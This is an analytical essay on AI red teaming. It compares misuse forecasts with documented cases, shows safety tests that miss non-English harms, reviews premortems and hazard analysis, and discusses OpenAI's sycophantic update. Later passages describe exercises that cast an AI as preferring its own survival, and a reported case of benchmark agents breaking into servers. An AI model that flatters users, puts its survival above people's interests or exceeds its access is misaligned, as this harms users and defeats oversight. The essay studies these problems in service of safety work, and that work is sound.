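In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed red teaming from a way of questioning plans to a search for faults in finished models. They propose starting before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, who might suffer if the product succeeds and how people might abuse it. Red teaming would then continue through design, data, development, release and maintenance until the company retires the system. It would involve lawyers, ethicists and people who know the field, as well as engineers.

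Microsoft's account, published earlier in 2025, already answers some of this. Its team tests whole products as well as models, and in one video application it found an out-of-date component, unrelated to the language model, that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that real attackers tend to prefer simple methods, and that an attack on a model may not work against the product built around it. But their team mostly tests things that already exist, when it is usually too late to ask whether the product was a good idea, and leaves the repairs to the people who built them.

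Ahmad and colleagues defend a narrower exercise on different grounds. They don't expect red teaming to assess every risk, and they want companies to combine it with other tests, outside assessments and research on how AI affects society. This is reasonable if somebody does the other work. Otherwise, a company may treat a good red-teaming result as evidence that the whole product is safe.

The complaint about easily measured harms is harder to answer, and automation probably makes the problem worse. Software like GPT-Red learns from a score, so it needs attacks whose success another program can detect. Some of GPT-Red's training tasks involved getting a model to reveal a secret number, which is easy to check. It would be much harder to score whether months of conversation had made a lonely person dependent on a chatbot. Microsoft's team has worked with experts in psychology, sociology and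 medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat distressed users, but Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that such harms are subjective and difficult to measure.

The findings of a broader exercise can be harder to check. A team that gets a model to reveal a secret has clearly found a fault, but if it warns that a product will damage users' friendships, its managers may have to wait years to learn whether it was right, as they do with a red cell's memo. Nobody seems to have tested whether the broader approach anticipates more harm than attacking the finished system does, and it would certainly take up more people's time.

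Some questions take little effort to ask early, though. With the furniture shop's chatbot, a team that tested only the model might spend days trying to make it insult customers. Someone playing a fraudster like Dana at the first design meeting could have asked why the chatbot needed to email any address a visitor typed in.

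## Did anyone foresee how AI would be misused?

Two well-known forecasts of AI misuse, from 2018 and 2020, are now old enough to check. Neither came from people playing attackers, so their record shows how much informed people can foresee without role-play. Role-play would have to beat that baseline, but these forecasts can't show whether it does.

### Where the forecasts came from

In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford for a workshop on how "bad actors" might use AI. On the first day they heard presentations, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for a second day and voted on which defences deserved more study. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the workshop's conclusions a year later, along with further research.

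"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covers only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It describes 19 kinds of attack (eight digital, five physical and six political) and illustrates some with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the robots at a German ministry, sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. In another, criminals use AI to find software flaws for a piece of ransomware called WannaLaugh, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 to get their data back. The paper offers these as illustrations, attaches no probabilities to them, and predicts that people will invent abuses its authors hadn't thought of.

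The second forecast, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more direct evidence. The security company Trend Micro, the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and the European Union's police agency (Europol) produced it together. In March 2020 they held a workshop with cybercrime investigators, members of the International Criminal Court and Europol's advisers. They also read underground forums, where they found someone advertising a tool that could clone a voice from a five-second recording. Reading criminals' posts is closer to asking attackers what they do than to imagining it. UNICRI (2020) announced the results that November, two years before ChatGPT was released.

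Developers also forecast risks in the system cards they publish when they release a model. Before OpenAI published its card for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts had tested early versions. The card covered subjects including influence operations, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. The experts' work was more testing than role-play. Forecasts like these are also hard to score, because developers try to prevent the harms they list.

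### What people did with generative AI

The most useful record of how AI has been misused is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Google. The team collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a private tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and a keyword search. Two researchers read each report and noted the tactics and, where they could tell, the goal.

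One case could involve several tactics, and the team's breakdown by goal lists 249 uses of a tactic. Of these, 37 were demonstrations or tests by researchers. The other 212 were by people with other goals and are a better basis for judging predictions about misuse.

People most often wanted to influence public opinion (66 uses), make money from products or services (51), or commit fraud (45). Harassment accounted for 16 uses and cyberattacks for three. In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which criminals had faked several colleagues. More typical cases took less effort, such as publishing many poor AI-written books on Amazon, making pictures of events that never happened, or selling a service that made women in photographs appear naked.

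Outside research, the team found only two attacks on AI systems themselves. One was a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures that damage any model trained on them. Brundage and colleagues had predicted this method, known as data poisoning, but expected criminals to use it against the public. The other was a chatbot built on a model that its makers had modified to give uncensored answers.

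Most of the misuse required little technical skill, and some of it didn't break the rules of the tools involved. Political candidates used AI to make themselves look better. For example, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used it to fill her campaign website with invented good news. A red team that counts only violations of a developer's policy would score a request for such content as harmless.

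More skilled misuse came later. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That November, it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with AI carrying out most of the operation. The same month, Google described malicious programs that use a language model to generate new code or commands while they run. The logs that Cisco's Talos recovered in 2026 also show malicious users working with AI programming tools.

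Ordinary fraud continued too, including the scams in Poipet that OpenAI interrupted in 2026. Companies' reports show that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is, because no company publishes a count of all the abuse on its service, including the abuse it missed.

### Hits and misses

The table compares the 2018 and 2020 forecasts with what happened. The fourth column gives the number of uses in Marchal and colleagues' data, excluding research.

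| Misuse | Who predicted it, and in what detail | First documented | Uses, 2023–24 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating someone to commit fraud | 2018, in general terms; 2020, down to a phone call from a friend in distress | March 2019 | 22 | Hit |
| Imitating politicians to sway opinion | 2018, including leaders making inflammatory remarks | 2019, in a disputed case | 20 | Hit |
| Invented people on social media | Both, as growth in something already happening | By 2019 | 29 | Hit |
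| Messages tailored to the victim | Both; 2018 with a full story | By 2023 | 5 | Hit, but rare in the data |
| Sexual images of children | 2020, as one of seven scenarios | By 2023 | 9 | Hit for 2020, miss for 2018 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Neither, though both described existing cases | Late 2017 | 22 | Miss |
| Books, articles and adverts in bulk, for profit | 2018 foresaw floods of text, but as a way to drown out real information | By 2023 | 14 | Right method, wrong motive |
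| Giving voices to the dead | Neither | August 2023 | A few | Miss |
| Break-ins run largely by AI | Both, in technical detail | 2025 | 3 cyberattacks of any kind | Hit, but late |
| Global ransomware epidemic driven by AI | 2018, as a full story | No known case | None | Not yet borne out |
| Robot that recognises and kills its target | 2018, as a full story | No known case | Outside the study | Not yet borne out |

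The prediction about voices gave useful warning. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording, and they expected people to use it for impersonation. Thirteen months later, the head of a British energy firm was tricked into transferring nearly £200,000 by a caller who imitated his chief executive's voice. A bank that read the forecast when it was published would have had a year to change how it checked transfer requests.

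Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol predicted the misuse of text-generating AI well. They published only five months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, but already thought GPT-3 could have as much impact as deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI). They expected criminals to use it to write convincing scam emails in less widely spoken languages, imitate a chief executive's writing style and produce working programs without knowing how to code.

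Forecasts of AI hacking were too early. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents at the 2017 Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. More than three years later, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol said that AI-assisted malware was still in its infancy and that most of the attacks were theoretical. The respondents could have been right about attacks that nobody detected, but it was a long time before one was publicly documented.

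AI recreations of dead people were a more complete surprise. In February 2024, two American campaign groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings and had them plead for gun control. TikTok users had earlier used AI to make dead or missing children appear to describe what had happened to them. The 2020 forecast mentioned such recreations only as a benefit for film studios that wanted to use deceased actors. It is debatable whether the campaigners misused the technology, which may be one reason people looking for criminal uses didn't think of theirs.

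### How the width of a category changes the score

The tactics Marchal and colleagues identified can serve as a checklist for scoring the two forecasts. A "yes" below means the forecasters described someone using AI in roughly that way in the future.

| Tactic | Uses | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 32 | Yes | Yes |
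| Inventing people | 29 | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricating evidence or events | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual images of adults | 22 | No | No |
| Altering a real person's likeness | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Copying work without permission | 11 | No | No |
| Sexual images of children | 9 | No | Yes |
| Tailoring messages to a target | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfeiting a brand or product | 3 | No | No |
| Poisoning training data | 1 | Yes | Yes |
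| Repurposing someone else's model | 1 | No | No |

The 2018 forecast covers seven of the 12 tactics, so its recall is 58%. Counting every use instead of every tactic raises its recall to 78% (166 of 212), because the seven include most of the common tactics. The 2020 forecast's recall is 67% by tactic and 83% by use, but forecasting was easier by then because several of the tactics were already in use. Another scorer could reasonably change two or three of the entries. For instance, giving both forecasts credit for sexual images of adults would raise recall by use to 89% for the 2018 forecast and 93% for the 2020 forecast.

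These figures are impressive for predictions made three to six years in advance, but they depend on broad categories. "Impersonating a real person", for example, covers a fake Putin declaring martial law, a cloned voice asking an employee for money, and a parody.

Recall falls to about 50% if a prediction must also get the goal right. Brundage and colleagues expected people to use the seven tactics mainly for political manipulation, fraud and cyberattacks, and those combinations of tactic and goal account for 107 of the 212 uses. Much of the drop comes from people who only wanted to sell something. Recall would be close to zero if a case had to match one of the stories, including its target and method. A forecast that people would use AI to deceive or harm one another would have 100% recall but be too vague to help anyone.

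A security team would probably get the most use out of predictions at the middle level, which give a tactic and a goal. From "Criminals will clone executives' voices to order payments," a bank can work out which procedure to change without knowing which executive will be impersonated.

Neither forecast ranked its predictions by likelihood, so neither can be scored properly on ranking. The number of scenarios gives a rough idea of the 2018 forecast's focus. Seven of its 19 kinds of attack involved hacking, disabling online services or attacking AI systems. In Marchal and colleagues' data, cyberattacks and real attacks on AI systems together account for five of 212 uses, or about 2%. Another five of the 2018 forecast's 19 kinds were physical attacks with robots or drones, which a study of generative AI would not have picked up.

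A ranking by severity would look different. The $25 million lost in one video call was probably more than the financial damage from hundreds of bad guidebooks, and a successful attack on a power grid could do far more damage than either. The forecasters may have chosen hacking and drones because they worried about the worst outcomes, but a reader who used their list to predict everyday complaints would still have prepared for the wrong things.

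### The abuse that forecasters had already seen

The failure to foresee the harm of sexual images made without consent is the most telling, because the forecasters knew about such images. In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing their report, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with famous women's faces added. Their report has a paragraph about these videos, which it treats as an early sign that people might stop trusting video and as an example of how much influence online platforms have, but it doesn't discuss the harm to the women.

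By 2020 the evidence on deepfakes was much stronger. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited a September 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, which found 15,000 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and nearly all of those used the faces of female celebrities. The three organisations acknowledged that pornography was still the main use of deepfakes. They then asked why criminals hadn't used the technology more, and proposed seven future scenarios, including share-price manipulation, fake evidence in court and extortion. One scenario dealt with sexual images of children, but none dealt mainly with sexual images of adults.

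Forecasters would have done better here simply to assume that people would keep doing what they were already doing, more easily and to more victims. They would then have predicted the undressing services of 2023. They might also have expected ordinary women and schoolgirls to soon join celebrities as victims, since the early tools needed hundreds of photographs of a person and newer ones needed only a few. Marchal and colleagues found that creating fake nude pictures of high school students, as a form of bullying, had become a prevalent trend.

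Asking the women in the videos what had happened to them might have been enough to foresee this misuse, without thinking like an attacker. The list of participants at the Oxford workshop includes people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and specialists in law, drones and weapons, but nobody from an organisation that supports victims of sexual abuse.

### Did they imagine the wrong attackers?

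One explanation for such misses is that people tend to imagine attackers as skilled and dramatic. The stories from 2018 fit this well. A story about a robot assassin is more exciting and easier to remember than one about a man selling fake travel guides.

However, Brundage and colleagues did not use role-play to come up with their stories, so playing an attacker can't be what made the stories dramatic. They also considered unskilled people. One of their main predictions was that AI would let more people carry out attacks that had once required expertise, including scammers who didn't speak their victims' language. That is close to what Marchal and colleagues found. Their analysis is more sober than their stories and has held up better.

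Evidence from people who did play or imagine attackers is mixed too. The students in the drone study mostly imagined dramatic attacks, such as crashing the drone. But a student playing the Royal Society's profiteer asked for a misleading advert, which is very like the misuse that came to dominate the record, so people can evidently play a petty attacker well when given that role.

The question people start from may matter more than the role they adopt. Someone who asks "What could I do with this AI system?" will look for impressive uses of AI. A real criminal is more likely to ask how to get money from a company, and will use AI only if it is cheaper or easier than the alternatives. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought criminals had been slow to adopt deepfakes partly because existing frauds worked well and cost less.

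This would also explain some of the timing. Voice fraud arrived quickly because it improved a scam that already made money. AI hacking arrived late, perhaps because ordinary hacking was good enough until programming agents could do much of the hacking themselves. A role-player with a budget and a choice of tools might have noticed this difference, but neither forecast included such an exercise.

Developers' priorities also differed from the misuse that followed. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and power-seeking, which were not common in the misuse of the following year. Their focus was defensible because some of these dangers would be severe even if they happened only once, and safeguards may have kept others rare.

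### What never reaches the record

Marchal and colleagues could count only misuse that somebody had noticed and reported, so their count overrepresents misuse that is meant to be seen. A fake recording of a politician is meant to reach as many people as possible, including journalists. Someone who uses AI to disguise malicious code wants nobody to notice it, and a company that discovers the code may prefer not to report it.

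Uneven reporting can greatly change how misuses rank by frequency. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 private frauds with cloned voices while campaigners release 100 fake recordings of politicians. If reporters hear about 1% of the frauds and 60% of the political fakes, the record will contain 10 frauds and 60 fakes. The political fakes will look six times as common as the frauds, although they are a tenth as common.

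Counts of misuse can also mislead because one robocall and one website that makes fake nude images of thousands of women can each count as a single case. Different units probably explain part of the difference between the 2019 survey, in which 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic, and the 2023–24 data, in which sexual images of adults make up about 10% of uses. The survey counted videos, and the later study counted tactics in news reports across text, sound and pictures, so neither figure shows how many people were harmed.

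Some reports of misuse are also wrong. In late 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. Many people thought it was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup. The video was probably genuine. If a database counted every such accusation as a real case, forecasters would wrongly get credit for predicting it. Brundage and colleagues also predicted that convincing fakes would let guilty people dismiss real evidence, and Marchal and colleagues report that prominent people have begun to do this.

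Companies' threat reports have different gaps. A developer sees what happens on its own service but not what people do with a model they have downloaded. It also decides which cases to publish, and may prefer those that show its investigators stopping a dangerous opponent. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that public incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. They are therefore likely to miss harm to people whom English-speaking journalists seldom write about.

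These gaps make the forecasts hard to grade. Some predictions that seem wrong, such as early AI hacking, may have come true without anyone discovering it. The forecasters may also have overlooked whole kinds of abuse that are missing from the record too, and those don't lower their score. Recall of 78% therefore means that they foresaw 78% of the misuse that reached the news, not of all misuse.

### Tested threats and real users

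Gaikwad argues that safety tests share this weakness. Developers decide in advance which harms to test for, and someone who searches that list thoroughly, whether a person or a program, won't learn what the list leaves out. He compares them with the experts who studied the security of bank cash machines. For years they concentrated on the mathematics of encryption. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed actual frauds and found that almost all of them exploited faulty installation, poor software or careless staff. (Anderson was also at the Oxford workshop in 2017.)

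Gaikwad wanted to see whether a current test misses some of a model's users. He used software to translate harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language collection, into five languages. He then gave Llama 3.1, a small model that anyone can download, 75 requests in each language, and another model judged the answers.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
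| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

Testing only in English would have found no unsafe answers. Across the other languages, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise about once in 770 tries if the true rates were equal. That somewhat overstates the certainty, because the same 75 requests appear in every language, so the answers aren't independent. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, and poor translation may have changed some requests.

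The experiment also tests only part of his argument. It shows that familiar harms can get past safeguards in unfamiliar languages, but not that the list omits harms that matter to Yoruba speakers, because every request was first written in English. UbuntuGuard, a project that Gaikwad cites, provides better evidence on that question. In it, 155 African experts wrote requests based on their own fields, and the results suggest that tests designed around English make models look safer than they are for African users.

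Even for harms on the list, a good result may prove little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either risky, giving harmful answers to a share *p* of the test's prompts, or safer, giving them half as often. If it answers all *n* prompts harmlessly, the odds that it is the risky kind should be multiplied by

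((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

A test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, would have the following effect on someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely.

| Harmful answers from the risky model | Chance it is risky after no harmful answers | Chance it is risky after exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

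A clean test result is strong evidence of safety only when harmful answers are common enough for the test to catch them. If a risky model should produce about five harmful answers in 520, even a result with one points towards the safer model. But if the risky model's rate is one in 100,000, it would pass the same test 99.5% of the time. The safer model would nearly always pass too, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety, yet a million similar attempts by users would produce about ten harmful answers from the risky model. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that a model is risky if the rate is below about one in 72,000.

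A skilled red team can do better than a long list of prompts if it succeeds much more often against risky models than against safe ones. In an example from Kaur, an attack campaign works against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the chance that the model is risky falls from 50% to 10%. If the campaign instead works against 90% of both kinds, the chance stays at 50% after a failure. An attack success rate alone can't distinguish these two campaigns.

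These calculations apply only to the harms a test covers. Kaur separately requires that the prompts resemble what people will ask once the model is in use. A developer could run a million prompts about bombs and computer viruses without learning whether a teenager can use the product to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude.

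## Does role-play help with failures that nobody intends?

Someone playing Dana, the invented fraudster who abuses the furniture shop's chatbot, can work out how she might get the money she wants, but an accident has no adversary whose goals anyone can adopt. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company hadn't intended this, and it began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

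Testers can play ordinary users instead, as the Good Samaritans did in the Royal Society's exercise, but that role does little to help them guess which innocent requests will go wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to AI, warns that designers can easily underestimate the range of behaviours their system can produce.

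Without an attacker, people need something else to reason from. In a premortem, they explain an imagined failure, and in a hazard analysis, they work through a fixed set of questions. In some tabletop exercises, a person plays the AI system.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein recommends that a project's leader explain the plan to the team and then announce that it has failed spectacularly. Team members write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any that politeness or office politics would normally keep them from mentioning. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

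Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might. Klein, like many who quote the result, describes this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons. Suppose a team normally lists ten reasons, four of them right. If a premortem raises the total to 13 without adding another right one, recall stays the same and precision falls from 40% to 31%.

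Several later experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's response to a security breach, and those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the exercise in a group made no significant difference. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought, and nobody tested this by carrying out either plan.

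An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to measuring foresight. They had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, look for risks in a real plan to change a torpedo's fuse so that it would explode near a target as well as on contact. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used found more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious, improbable problems that the original planners had missed. This is good evidence, but it comes from about 20 teams and one project. Some of the benefit may also come from writing down ideas alone before talking, which tends to produce more ideas even without an imagined failure.

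Army cadets at Michigan Technological University tried the premortem on plans that they then carried out. *Premortem light*, an earlier account of the study, describes small teams completing six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short premortem for half of them and their usual planning for the rest. With the premortem, the 52 cadets (48 in the earlier account) made fewer errors and got stuck on one approach less often, without taking longer overall. However, the errors were largely within the cadets' control, whereas an AI product's failures also depend on what millions of strangers do with it.

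It's unclear how much treating the failure as certain matters. Other experiments at the university compared the premortem with imagining a worst case. In one with 72 participants, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons. In another, with 82 participants and a different plan, the premortem produced more.

A premortem can also point people towards the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less confident, but they tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams may behave differently. But a developer's staff could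 easily blame an imagined failure on hostile journalists or a rival's better product, when the useful answer was that they had trained the model on the wrong signal.

### One control loop, step by step

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for possible accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes several versions that could be applied to AI. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask how each part of a process could depart from its design. In failure mode and effects analysis, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) covers, engineers start with a component, ask how it could fail and trace the effects.

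System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at how one part of a system controls another. It can therefore find accidents in which every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. For example, STPA could be used to analyse an AI assistant that reminds an elderly man to take his heart tablets.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is serious illness. The hazard, a state that could lead to that loss, is having too much or too little of the drug in his body.
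2. **Control structure.** The assistant is the controller, and the man's tablet-taking is the process it controls. It acts by sending reminders, and his replies are its feedback.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how a reminder, or the lack of one, could produce the hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe. Applying the checklist to the reminder might produce the following.

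| Problem | Unsafe action | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The man gets no reminder | He muted his phone at a concert |
| Incorrect | The assistant tells him to take two tablets instead of one | It found an old prescription in his email |
| Mistimed | The reminder comes five hours late | He flew from London to New York, and his phone switched to local time |
| Wrong order | It tells him to take a tablet before a blood test instead of after | The test is in his calendar, but the clinic's instructions are in a letter |
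| Too long | Reminders continue after his treatment ends | His doctor told him to stop by phone |
| Stopped early | Reminders end while he still needs the drug | He said he had "finished the white ones", meaning that he had run out |

When the man flies to New York, his phone shows the right time, the assistant sends the reminder at eight as he asked, and he takes the tablet at once. Nothing is broken, and an analyst could find this problem without imagining anyone who wants to hurt the man. Each scenario also suggests a fix, such as having the assistant ask whether he has run out of tablets or his doctor has told him to stop.

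The checklist prompts the analyst to consider reminders that stop too early, but she still has to think of the misunderstanding that stops them. It also takes a lot of work, since an assistant with 40 kinds of action needs 240 entries before anyone considers how two actions might combine. The students who used STRIDE found only 36% of the relevant threats in a smaller exercise of this type. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models worked through the checklist effectively, which may help with the workload.

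Researchers have begun to apply STPA to much larger problems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. This is sensible, but a developer can meet it only by knowing what those capabilities are. Nobody seems to have compared an STPA of an AI product with the accidents that followed, so it is unknown what share of accidents STPA anticipates.

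### What OpenAI's checks missed

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses and rewarding the ones that score well. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

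Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new model.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
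| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing a model update specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's managers had to choose between the testers' concerns and the good test results, and they released the update.

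Having more people play attackers probably wouldn't have helped, because a fraudster gains little from a chatbot's praise. A premortem might have helped, because staff already knew about sycophancy and could well have listed it if asked to imagine that the update had failed and explain why. The exercise would also have encouraged the testers to say what was bothering them. But the managers had already heard that something seemed wrong and decided that the numbers mattered more, so a longer list of worries might not have changed their minds.

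OpenAI was using ratings to control the model's behaviour, and a hazard analyst would have asked when those ratings could be misleading. One answer is that people sometimes like advice that is bad for them. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar mistake by developers who were worried about bias but chose a proxy measure that hid it.

All this is easier to see in hindsight. Fischhoff's students also thought that the evidence pointed towards whichever outcome they had been told about. "Slightly off" is a vague warning that could also describe a harmless flaw, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that caused no trouble. The case shows that safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users can leave a serious problem unmeasured, but it doesn't prove that either method would have worked.

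It also shows a limit to asking people directly, which worked well for the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment. Asking people what they like won't reveal a harm they enjoy or don't notice. OpenAI did ask users, through the trial, and they approved.

### Users who are easier to harm

A chatbot's flattery is more dangerous for some users than for others. Someone with a silly business idea may waste an afternoon on it, but someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on him may act on the chatbot's agreement. OpenAI acknowledged that the update raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

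Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a model's answers depends on who is asking in *Safe for Whom?* They wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice made up users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a specific made-up user.

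The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For moderately vulnerable users, health advice scored about 4, but financial advice scored about the same as before. For example, a suggestion to skip breakfast is harmless to most people but could be dangerous to someone who takes insulin.

In a second study, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that users said they were most likely to mention, and another used the facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither version closed the gap. A tester who writes realistic questions therefore also needs someone who knows what the user left out to judge the answers.

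The exact scores may not mean much, because the researchers didn't check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings. A model that has just read a list of someone's troubles may mark down almost any advice. Newer models may also ask more questions before answering.

Someone playing an attacker will usually think of vulnerable people only as targets, if at all. A tester can play the vulnerable person instead, as Microsoft's red team did with users in distress. But Kempermann and colleagues' result depended on details that the professionals supplied, and a tester who didn't know about the insulin wouldn't find the problem, however well they played the role.

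### Playing the machine

When nobody intends a failure, role-players could perhaps treat the AI system itself as the adversary, since it might pursue goals of its own. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing an AI system in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. About a dozen people played roles including a US president, the president's chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and Adler's character became more capable as the game went on.

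A dice roll gave the character its values, which put its own survival above what was right for humanity. The exercise could explore what might happen if an AI system had those values, but it couldn't show whether a real system would have them. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans than his. People often misjudge even their spouses, so there is little reason to trust their intuitions about a mind that doesn't exist yet.

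Other exercises focus on the people who would have to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as senior US officials during a huge cyberattack, and in the second round they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control were responsible. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they concluded the government needed a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written before any crisis.

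These findings about what officials would need are useful, but they aren't evidence that such an attack will happen, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to prepare under uncertainty. The same is true of the ten exercises in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2026), whose 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 exercises in about a year, but that count doesn't show how likely any of the scenarios is.

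In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, people play governments and AI developers racing to build more powerful systems. In *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025), one of the game's makers says the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. That is a claim about the real world, but the article also reports that the makers struggle to keep up with progress in AI. Players who start from an outdated picture may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

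The referee can affect the result as much as the players. Green's simulated interactions hardly needed a referee, since the outcome was whatever the two sides agreed. In an AI exercise, someone has to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or a safeguard holds, and the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 showed how much such decisions can influence a game.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this effect with 378 actions from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the AI referees' rulings could change an outcome. When the referees could set the difficulty of each action freely, rerunning the same referee changed 14–16% of outcomes, or about six of the 42 actions in an average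 game. When they could only adjust a number from a rulebook, rerunning the same referee changed 3–6%.

Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but because 24 went one way and 16 the other, the number of successes changed by only eight. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared. Human referees may be more or less consistent than these models. Epstein measured how much the rulings varied, not whether they were right. A strict rulebook does not make a game accurate, and nobody has the data to write a reliable one for a superintelligence.

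### Watching real agents

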